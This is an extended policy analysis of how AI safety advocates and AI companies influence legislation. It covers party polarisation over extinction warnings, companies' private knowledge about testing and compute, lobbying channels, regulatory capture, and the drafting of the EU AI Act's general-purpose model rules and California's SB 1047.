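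An advocacy group could run the missing experiment itself. It would ask every office to support the same clause on model testing, but randomly choose whether each briefing justified the clause by the danger of extinction or of cyberattacks on hospitals. It would then record which offices accepted a meeting, endorsed the clause or co-sponsored it. ControlAI's 160 British meetings, split evenly, would have been barely enough to distinguish a sign-up rate of one in three from one in two, and too few to detect a smaller difference. Several groups would have to pool their meetings, and each would have to use the pitch it believed was weaker in half of its meetings.

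### Party politics and the "doomer" label

Research on state legislatures suggests that the parties disagree less about whether a new risk is serious than about how to address it. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, with responses from 129 offices in 44 states. When asked whether AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern or would not be hard to address, 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans chose major concern. But 67 percent of Democrats wanted formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Republicans were also about 31 points less likely to support building up the government's own AI expertise.

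Jacobson and colleagues also studied four state laws passed between 2019 and 2022. In Idaho, supporters of a bill on software that assesses defendants before trial first argued that the software could be racially biased. An opponent from the state's association of defence lawyers called this "a theoretical potential problem", an objection also raised against warnings about superintelligence. The bill's Republican sponsor shifted the argument to the public's right to see how the software worked, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously. In Colorado, debate over a bill on AI in insurance pricing stayed centred on discrimination, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. Jacobson and colleagues conclude that cooperation is easier when AI seems to create a new problem than when it seems to worsen one the parties already fight over.

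By that reasoning, advocates should be able to warn of extinction without losing influence, because neither party had a settled position on it. But the evidence is thin. Fewer than 2 percent of the 7,355 legislators invited took part, they answered before ChatGPT was released, and the reported questions were about social and ethical risks, not extinction. Legislators who agree that AI is worrying in general may also disagree once a bill says who must do what.

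The survey also asked legislators whom they would listen to. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did, and both parties put academics second on average for ethical and social questions. Warnings from company heads and scientists should therefore have carried more weight with Republicans than the same warnings from campaigners, but in 2026 the White House attacked the company heads directly.

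The break-in at Hugging Face in July and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September brought extinction warnings to a much larger audience. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that politicians in London increasingly wanted AI formally recognized as a security threat, with the Labour peer Luciana Berger leading the effort through ControlAI. In Washington, Senator Bernie Sanders brought experts to brief senators on 16 September. A week later he and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it, and one said that existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

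Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that on 14 September Trump called the industry's warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" and accused Democrats of stoking the panic. David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, had already described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. According to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, Sacks told CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that "this is becoming a panic" and suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups with their own interests were amplifying such attacks online, but concedes that well-funded groups are also spreading the warnings and that any powerful interest deserves scepticism.

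The accusation is awkward for advocates because someone who believes in a conspiracy can see employees who gave up money to speak out as part of it. In the terms of the Bayes example, such a listener thinks a resignation is about equally likely whether or not the danger is real, so a resignation no longer changes their mind.

The attacks did not immediately end access to legislators. The Republican-controlled House science committee held its briefing with METR and the developers the day after Trump's posts. The right also remained divided, and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, attended an AI conference alongside Sanders that month.

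Party loyalty affects public endorsements more, because they put a member's name on a list that opponents can read. Sanders and Casar's bill would create a new department, require federal approval before deployment and set prison terms of up to 20 years, the kind of regulation that divided the parties in the state survey. Its supporters have also tied it to the left. The progressive site Daily Kos hosts a Food & Water Watch petition for the bill, *Congress*, which cites "top AI scientists" who put the chance that AI wipes out humanity above 10 percent. Some scientists do give estimates that high, but in a survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance of outcomes such as extinction. A Republican who wants to sponsor a testing rule in 2027 will probably find it easier to defend as protection for hospitals and power grids, even if extinction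 is the member's real concern.

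## What AI companies know that legislators and advocates do not

A legislator who sponsors a rule on model testing has to decide what developers should test for, how often and at what cost. Most of the people who know the answers work for the companies the rule would bind. Companies have an information advantage when they know things that legislators cannot find out or check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes this advantage from gaps in the science, which affect everyone. Developers can't fully explain why their models behave as they do, so a company may not know whether its model is dangerous. But it knows what it has built, tested and spent, and it can keep those facts to itself.

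### Five kinds of private knowledge

Companies use new models internally before releasing them, and may never release some. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) focuses on what it calls privileged tasks, such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating models and maintaining the company's core infrastructure. Employees and embedded evaluators can see how a model performs on that work, and so can a government body if the company gives it early access. Everyone else has to wait for the release, when anyone with an account can test the model. The company's advantage therefore lasts as long as a model stays internal and shrinks quickly after release.

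A developer knows how each version of a model performed on internal tests and what safety problems came up during development. Outsiders can repeat a published test on the released model, but they can't test discarded versions or discover tests that the company never mentioned. Suppose a company runs 20 safety tests, the model fails four, and the company publishes 12 of the 16 passes. An outside laboratory that repeats those 12 tests will confirm every result without learning of the four failures. Only someone who sees the complete list of results, such as an embedded evaluator or a regulator with the power to demand it, can find them.

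**Training compute and cost.** Training compute is the number of calculations a company performs to train a model. Outsiders can estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run. If 50,000 chips can each do 10¹⁵ calculations a second, reach 40 percent of that speed in practice and run for 90 days (7.8 million seconds), the total is

50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶.

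An outsider might infer the number of chips from a data center's power supply, but the other figures are harder to get. Someone who knows only that the chips reached 30 to 50 percent of full speed for 60 to 120 days would estimate a total between 0.8 × 10²⁶ and 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so this outsider could not tell whether the law covered the model. A cloud provider that rented out the chips would know much more, and a regulator could ask for the records. The cost is even harder to estimate because it also depends on prices the company negotiated privately.

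AI companies know how well they protect their models, including which employees can copy one and how quickly the company would notice a theft. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a model in internal use may be more valuable than anything the company has released, but protecting it takes a large early investment and slows deployment. A company therefore has a reason to spend too little on security and to tell legislators that it spends enough. Former employees such as William Saunders can contradict it, as can security agencies and professional testers who try to break in. Publishing the details would help thieves, so legislators would probably have to rely on an inspector who reports in confidence.

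Companies know less about the cost of compliance than about the other four matters, because the cost depends on wording that legislators haven't settled. A company does know how much of the required work it already does. A former congressional staffer told Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, that large companies may want the law to copy their existing practices, so that they avoid new spending while competitors have to catch up. Legislators can ask outside testers what they charge. They can also ask both a developer that opposes the rule and one that supports it, since the opponent has a reason to overstate the cost and the supporter has a reason to understate it.

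Companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists intellectual property, competition and model security as legitimate grounds for disclosing little about training data. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* adds that information a company gives to government may reach competitors through a security breach or a transparency law. These are strong arguments against publishing everything, but much weaker arguments against sharing information with a regulator that can keep it confidential.

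### How companies pass it on

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in January and February 2024 about how industry influences American policy. They showed the experts a list of possible channels and asked which mattered most. The table gives the six that came up most often.

| Channel | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers consider | 15 |
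| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners, panels and other direct lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding, jobs and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing only favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Relying on the prestige of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing press coverage | 7 |

Of the companies' methods, only information management depends directly on private knowledge. Much of the agenda-setting the experts described used arguments anyone can examine, such as the claim that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China. The companies could therefore keep using several of their most common methods even if they disclosed everything.

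The counts record how often a subject came up, not its effect, and showing interviewees a list probably prompted some of their answers. No interviewee worked for a company that develops general-purpose models, and only two had worked for Congress, so most were describing how other people were lobbied. The interviews also took place before any American state had enacted a frontier AI law.

An expert at a technical research organisation told Wei and colleagues that elected officials feel obliged to meet lobbyists because refusing looks like a snub. In these private meetings, lobbyists often offer to explain the technology. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* (2024) quotes Craig Albright of the Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, as saying that on AI "we are pushing on an open door". Albright called education the main thing the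 group does. Safety advocates use the same method. Varun Krovi, who lobbied for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, said that briefings build trust because the lobbyist isn't asking for a vote on any bill.

A private briefing also has no opposing expert to correct the company. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that publicly support regulation are much less supportive in private. The former staffer said companies prefer to fight in the "technical weeds", and compared arguing with them there to arguing with the military about its own statistics. An office that joins the technical argument has to rely on figures that only the company can produce. It could instead ask questions that don't depend on those figures, such as who should bear the cost if the company is wrong.

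Many AI companies have hired lobbying firms that employ former congressional staff. These lobbyists know how an office works and what worries its members, so they can present a company's technical case in a form the office will accept. This fits the finding of Bertrand and colleagues that clients pay more for connections than for expertise. One of Wei's interviewees recalled that a top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was then the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI Insight Forum. Microsoft might have got two places anyway as OpenAI's main backer. The experts disagreed about how much such hiring mattered in AI, though some expected it to grow once there were rules to interpret.

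Legislative staff who distrust a company's figures may call a university, but many academic AI researchers also depend on the industry. Asu Ozdaglar, who heads electrical engineering and computer science at MIT, told ABC News that academics need access to computing resources to keep up with industry. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that most academic computer scientists have worked for large technology companies or received money from them. It also finds that a 2024 proposal for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose the industry ties of five of its 17 authors. Such ties don't make an expert wrong, but staff should ask about them before treating a professor as an independent check.

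### Who testified in the Senate

Hearings are more open than briefings, since witnesses with other views can answer a company on the record. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. They covered general rules for AI, journalism, election deepfakes and the testimony of company insiders. Leach writes that industry representatives made up ten of 16 participants, but the paper's own list has 21 witnesses. The share depends on whom one counts:

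| Who counts as industry in Leach's list | Witnesses | Share of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Those labelled only as technology industry | 8 | 38% |
| Also those with both an academic or research label and an industry one | 11 | 52% |
| Also those labelled as formerly in the industry | 13 | 62% |

The narrowest count best measures how many witnesses spoke for companies, because the widest includes Saunders and Helen Toner, who came to criticise the industry. Even 38 percent is about four times the 9 percent that Ban and colleagues found for company witnesses across all congressional hearings since 1960, although a series on AI would naturally call more AI companies. Three of the eight company witnesses led start-ups and appeared at the deepfakes hearing. Only Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft represented companies that build or finance frontier models. Every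 hearing included at least one academic or public official.

Leach also traces how claims changed as senators took them up. Altman told the first hearing that OpenAI hoped its tools would one day help with climate change and curing cancer, but that current systems couldn't do so. At the second hearing the chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer and helping to stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses", without that caveat. Blumenthal and the side of the debate that included NVIDIA executive William Dally both treated AI's spread as unstoppable, and Blumenthal doubted that development would pause.

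The quotations show that senators and companies used similar language, but not that the senators learned it from the companies. Blumenthal could have met these ideas elsewhere, and the largest claim came from an academic, Stuart Russell, who valued the technology at $14 quadrillion or more. Leach chose representative passages and didn't count how often senators repeated or rejected what companies said. At most, the hearings show that companies' private knowledge rarely came up, since the claims Leach quotes were forecasts and general arguments.

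### What companies put in writing

Federal agencies must invite written comments on most proposed rules, and they often ask for comments before they have a proposal. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected the comments on 40 federal requests and proposals concerning AI. After they removed comments shorter than two pages and duplicates from mass campaigns, 2,664 remained. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited and compared commenters, controlling for comment length.

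The first column of figures below applies their estimated ratios to the four sources they expect in a business comment of typical length. The other columns concern research papers. A preprint is a paper its authors have posted before peer review.

| Commenter | Sources cited at typical length | Share of cited research by the commenter's own organisation | Share of that research in preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
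| Business | 4.0 | 15.6% | 64.1% (75 of 117) |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 | 1.6% | 28.6% (2 of 7) |
| Government | 8.6 | 15.6% | 18.5% (5 of 27) |
| Civil society | 9.3 | 13.7% | 48.6% (87 of 179) |
| University | 9.6 | 40.3% | 38.5% (178 of 462) |

Civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many sources as businesses, and universities cited 2.4 times as many. Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone give little support to the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. They also see a conflict between industry's calls for evidence-based policy and how little evidence companies cite.

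The number of citations is a poor measure of an information advantage, though. A company that reports how its own model behaves has no outside source to cite, so its comment could contain a lot of private knowledge and no references. Companies may also expect officials to believe them without sources. Tran and colleagues left out reports attached to comments, where companies may put their data. Their business category covers companies of every kind, so we can learn little from it about the few that build frontier models.

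The preprint figure also needs caution, because it rests on 117 citations and Tran and colleagues present it as a pattern for further study. Preprints are normal in AI research and made up 42 percent of all research papers cited. The paper's discussion says that businesses cite their own research most often, but its figures show that universities do so far more. Just 38 commenters, from several kinds of organisation, accounted for 55 percent of self-citations.

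Comments go to agencies, not legislators, and the study didn't measure whether they changed anything. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. The result is still encouraging for safety advocates, because they can supply public evidence as well as any company and already cite more of it.

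### Whether this amounts to capture

Critics often describe the companies' position as regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as a process in which an industry, through its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore provide:

- an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong
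- evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's
- evidence that the industry meant to cause the move, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it

An industry's satisfaction with a rule does not prove capture. Carpenter and Moss give the example of Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who wrote to a railway president in 1892 advising him not to seek repeal of the law that created the new federal railway commission. Olney predicted that the commission would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". Later writers quoted the letter as proof of capture, but it shows only what one interested observer expected.

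Carpenter (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, warns that a rule can match an industry's wishes for reasons other than regulatory capture. Officials may be representing legitimate interests, or the industry and the public may want the same thing. For example, a rule that sends reports of AI incidents to a government office and not to the press would please developers, but it might also keep dangerous details from criminals.

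The evidence on AI meets the third requirement only in part and the others hardly at all. Wei and colleagues describe plenty of deliberate effort by companies. But their interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. It is also hard to show that policy moved. ABC News reported in 2024 that lawmakers and lobbyists credited the industry's educational campaign with the lack of federal legislation, but lobbyists gain from claiming credit. Carpenter and Moss point out that the filibuster, the need for two chambers to agree and the presidential veto also keep American policy from changing.

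Most of Wei's interviewees did not think AI policy was already captured. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, are more alarmed and argue that the companies' control of narrative and regulation threatens the rule of law. To meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, one must show both how companies interfere and what policy would have been without them. Carpenter and Moss accept that requiring proof of intent may miss some real cases, but they think mistaken claims of capture are far more common. The public interest is also hard to define, and in an essay for ProMarket Carpenter suggests measuring it by the intent of a statute. This works for an agency that applies a law, but not for a legislature that is still writing one.

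People also use "capture" for opposite complaints, so a developer that supports a testing rule and one that opposes it can each accuse the other of it. The older theory holds that established companies seek strict rules to keep out competitors. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies it to AI, warning that large technology companies will probably shape the rules meant to constrain them, and concludes that legislators should mostly rely on existing general law. Most of Wei's interviewees feared weak rules or none, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. Coglianese, in *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, observes that whether people see capture depends on their definitions, their values and what they assume would have happened otherwise.

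Companies argue that writing good rules requires their knowledge, and Wei and colleagues largely agree. They call some industry participation both inevitable and desirable because it gives regulators technical expertise and information about what is happening inside companies. One interviewee said companies may sincerely want workable rules because badly designed ones are bad for business. The former staffer described a hearing where witnesses from a cryptocurrency exchange mixed real expertise with points that suited the company. Without those witnesses, legislators would have missed useful expertise.

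This is a good reason to consult companies, but not to consult only them or to do so in private. A committee that needs a developer's estimate of testing costs can ask for the estimate and its assumptions in writing, then show both to a rival developer and an outside evaluator. Safety advocates can help by telling staff which figures to request. Even without knowing the figures, they can notice when a company has published its passing results but not the number of tests it ran.

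## How company information shaped the EU rules for general-purpose AI

In 2023, EU legislators decided that the AI Act should regulate AI models as well as the products built on them, although AI companies held most of the facts about the models. The model rules apply to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other firms build into their products. Campaigners have since obtained some of the companies' lobbying papers, so outsiders can compare what the companies asked for with what the law says.

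### From products to models

The Commission proposed the Act in 2021 as a product-safety law. Duties depended on how people used an AI system, and the maker of an underlying model only had to cooperate with the firms that built on it. Governments in the Council then changed course with almost every presidency, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*. The Slovenian presidency excluded general-purpose AI, and the French presidency brought it back for high-risk uses. The text agreed under the Czech presidency in December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release, left the details to the Commission.

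Legislators now needed to know whether the danger lay in the model or in its use, and neither side needed secret information to argue its case. Microsoft told the Commission in March 2023 to regulate "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), and OpenAI had argued the same before ChatGPT came out. The Future Society, a safety-minded think tank, replied that the models were opaque and that their developers warned regulators of great dangers while racing to build more capable ones. A firm that builds a product on someone else's model can't see how the developer trained or tested it, so a law that regulated only products would put the duty on the party that knows less.

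Industry had far more opportunities than civil society to make its case to MEPs, who recorded 277 meetings on AI between January and mid-October 2023, 185 of them with companies and trade associations and about one in ten with civil society. The busiest month was March, when Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the MEPs leading on the Act, proposed classing systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. In June Parliament adopted a milder version that would require developers of what it called foundation models to identify and reduce foreseeable risks with the help of independent experts. Corporate Europe Observatory attributes the change to lobbying, but the conservative MEP Axel Voss had also objected that the first version would cover many harmless activities.

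### The campaign for self-regulation

Parliament, the Council and the Commission then negotiated the final text in private. Meta sent governments a 134-page table in the format the negotiators used, with a column giving Meta's wording for dozens of articles. Microsoft asked them to "remove references to independent experts". Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) argued that compulsory outside testing was disproportionate because there were too few qualified testers and the results were "core elements of proprietary data". Anyone could look into the shortage of testers, but only Google could say how much a test would reveal about its models, and it had a reason to exaggerate.

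Two European start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, probably achieved more with less technical detail. Mistral had 22 employees and a well-connected adviser in Cédric O, a former French digital minister. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, and argued in its lobbying papers that the law should cover applications, not models, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. The German government adopted this argument. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct* (2023). The start-ups offered their governments the prospect of a national AI industry, which in Bouwen's terms is information about the domestic interest.

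Negotiators settled the model rules on 7 December. Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed, while Corporate Europe Observatory called the deal a major victory for the big developers. Both were partly right. The three governments did not get their voluntary system, because the Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks (large-scale harms from such models), report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. But the deal dropped Parliament's provisions for independent experts and checks on fundamental rights, and it let developers show compliance through a code of practice that nobody had yet written. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the Act "perfectly manageable for us". This is weak evidence of capture, but compared with Parliament's June text, the law did move towards the companies'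 position on outside scrutiny.

### The compute threshold

Negotiators also had to decide which models would carry the heavier duties. The Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* traces the idea of measuring compute to the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, and cites a July 2023 paper that suggested 10²⁶. This is the clearest case of safety researchers' technical information reaching the text of the law, though they didn't supply the final number. Negotiators discussed figures from 10²¹ to 10²⁶. The Council presidency's draft of 28 November (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023) still had 10²⁶, and the *GPAI Compromise proposal* (2023) of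 6 December had 10²⁵. Neither draft records who asked for the change.

Compute has a practical advantage over any test of what a model can do, because developers know it early. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains that developers allocate computing power before training starts, so they can tell in advance that a model will exceed the compute threshold. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing.

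The EU's low threshold also helps outsiders. The hypothetical 50,000-chip cluster in the previous section performs 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so it would pass the EU's threshold in about six days and California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 58. The outsider in that example could not tell whether California's law applied, but could be certain that the EU's did, because even the lowest estimate was eight times the EU's threshold.

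The company's knowledge matters when a model's training compute is close to the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that the total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. A developer that spends 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations on the main training run, 0.15 × 10²⁵ on synthetic data and 0.05 × 10²⁵ on fine-tuning reaches 1.1 × 10²⁵ and must notify, but an outsider who knew only about the main run would think the model exempt. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that regulators rely on self-reported figures from companies. By July 2024, only one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, had an officially reported figure above the threshold, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Researchers had to estimate the figures for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

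Compute is also a poor measure of danger. Google's paper compared two models trained with the same compute, only one of them carefully tested, and observed that better methods let smaller models match larger ones. The objection is sound, and researchers who favour thresholds concede much of it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls compute "a very imperfect proxy" for risk, though one that is easy to measure. But Google wanted performance tests instead, and admitted that these were not yet well defined and would need "close collaboration" with providers. In 2023, regulators would have had to ask developers which tests to use, so a compute threshold, which any developer can calculate, gave companies less room to influence the outcome.

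Under the Act, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as test results and number of users, and a developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk. Most of the evidence for that argument would come from the developer. The legal scholar Hacker (2023) thought the threshold was too high from the start because it covered only GPT-4 and perhaps three other models.

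### Who wrote the Code of Practice

The Act's duties for general-purpose AI were vague because they were added late, and the EU's usual standards bodies were too slow to specify them, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). The Commission's new AI Office therefore appointed 13 independent experts to lead four working groups and write a code between September 2024 and spring 2025. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards. The vice-chairs of other groups included Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and Rishi Bommasani of the Stanford research centre that had sent negotiators a compromise text in December 2023 (Stanford CRFM (2023)). People who had offered technical advice on the law were now drafting its details, which gave them more direct access than lobbyists had.

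The chairs produced three drafts, in November and December 2024 and March 2025, and revised each after comments from participants. They knew the published research on testing as well as the companies did but knew less about what developers did internally and what new duties would cost them, so they held workshops open only to model developers. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of those invited, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. Some 350 other organisations submitted questions through an app, voted on them and reacted with emojis, but could speak only if they had secured a slot in advance. Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that they never received the promised minutes of the developers' workshops. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft, when the organisers said that only minor changes were still possible.

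Google, by contrast, complained that developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Developers were outnumbered, but a place in a small workshop gives more influence than a vote in an app. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some civil society groups praised the process as inclusive but said that its speed and the technical knowledge it required were barriers. A rights group with one employee working on the Code would have struggled to keep up even with a seat in every meeting.

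### What changed in the text

The table compares three provisions with their final versions. The first is from Parliament's 2023 position, and the other two are from the Code's second draft.

| Provision | Earlier text | Final text | Who asked for less | Private information behind the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Developers reduce risks with the help of independent experts | The Act doesn't require outside testers. The Code does, with exceptions | Microsoft, Google, the US government | Some. Only developers know what a test would expose |
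| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that every developer of an advanced model must assess | Not on the fixed list of risks, but a developer must consider what else could be systemic | Google and Microsoft | None. The argument was about the Act's scope |
| Copyright in datasets bought or taken from others | "Copyright due diligence" | No such commitment | Google and Microsoft | Some. The argument was legal, but only developers know what is in their data |

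The chairs restored much of what the negotiators had removed on outside testing. The final Code asks developers of the most advanced models to bring in independent evaluators, but excuses a developer whose model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or who searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception addresses Google's 2023 concern that testers were scarce. It could matter a great deal because testing bodies such as METR and Apollo are small.

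Corporate Europe Observatory found that Google and Microsoft had used identical words to ask for the change on discrimination, which the third draft moved to an optional list. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General-Purpose AI Code*, the drafters explained that firms further down the chain should be responsible for applications that infringe human rights. Microsoft had made a similar argument to the Commission in 2023. The final Code still leaves fundamental rights off its fixed list, which covers the safety advocates' main concerns: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The chairs' expertise may explain part of this, but the Act's recitals already mentioned weapons and loss of control.

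The third draft weakened the copyright commitment on other people's datasets from due diligence to "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information", and the final version dropped it. A non-profit working on AI governance told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". Safety groups may have kept more of their provisions partly because companies fought harder over copyright.

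In March 2025 Benifei and other lawmakers wrote that the drafts of the Code were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" the law (ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech*, 2025). After the Code appeared on 10 July, Benifei told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that lawmakers had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright but that model providers had also "obtained important concessions" (IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*).

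### Expertise and the power to refuse

Bouwen predicted that technical information would count most where officials draft rules, and that companies would therefore have the best access there. The pattern of access fits this prediction reasonably well. Developers had their own workshops with the Code's drafters, and in the Council the start-ups that governments hoped to turn into national champions had more access than their size would suggest. Access to Parliament fits less well. Bouwen expected European associations to lead there, but Google, Microsoft and the American Chamber of Commerce had the most meetings. MEPs were drafting their own provisions on models at the time, which may explain the difference.

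Influence is harder to attribute to technical information. The requests that succeeded rested mostly on legal arguments or on Europe's competitiveness, and the companies also had leverage because the Code was voluntary. Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, months before there was a final text. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, argue that the Commission had let signatures become the measure of the Code's success, which allowed every developer to threaten not to sign. They also report that leading American companies had exclusive access to the latest version that June. Paul Nemitz is a former Commission director and Amin Oueslati works for The Future Society, so both had a side in the dispute. If they are right, the Commission was probably seeking the companies' consent by then, since the time for collecting technical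 advice had passed. The US government added pressure with a letter in which it called the Code too burdensome and asked for a pause in the Act.

Meta refused to sign the code, as it had said it would. Most other leading developers signed, and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. Developers who don't sign must still obey the Act and show that they comply by other means, which Nemitz and Oueslati expect to take much more work. The Commission therefore had a stronger position than it seemed to believe.

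### Amendments and enforcement

The model duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them followed a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that Parliament adopted in June 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who considers the Act too demanding, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels only gained time. *Regulating AI Agents* identifies late technical standards for high-risk systems as one main cause of the delay. An anonymous source in the standards process told Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology companies led it because few non-profits can spare the hours. The Code, which independent scientists wrote, missed its May 2025 deadline by only two months, but it covered a handful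 of companies, while the standards must serve many industries.

Under the omnibus, the AI Office will also generally supervise companies that make both a model and the system built on it, while national authorities will remain in charge of a list of exceptions (Digital Watch's *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes*).

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). These powers are the EU's most direct response to the companies' information advantage, because officials no longer depend on what developers volunteer. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

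Those staff may soon have many more models to watch. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would pass the threshold of 10²⁵ training operations within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, though experts and governments had urged it to. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶, as some experts recommend, would let the unit concentrate on the most advanced models. It would also put more models close to the threshold, where the exact total matters and only the developer knows it.

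The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who advises on compliance. Each was titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler found them less simple than the title suggests.

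## How company information shaped American frontier AI laws and bills

In Brussels, companies gained leverage over the Code of Practice by threatening not to sign it. American states wrote binding laws, so companies there had to persuade legislators or, failing that, a governor who could veto the bill. California's legislature was the first to pass a frontier AI bill, and the dispute over it shaped later laws and bills.

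### SB 1047 and its opponents

The final version of Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. The drafters needed no inside knowledge to choose these thresholds. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had already used 10²⁶ operations, and the bill calculated cost from average market prices for cloud computing, which outsiders can look up, rather than from a developer's private contracts.

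Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. It would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent such harms, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. An outside auditor would have checked its compliance every year.

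Meta objected that once a company publishes its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), it cannot control what other people do with them. Any computer scientist could confirm that, and Wiener limited the shutdown duty to models still under the developer's control. Independent experts disagreed on whether the benefits of open release justified the risk. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford warned that the bill would hurt universities and open research, while Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported it. Li had co-founded a start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz, one of the bill's main opponents.

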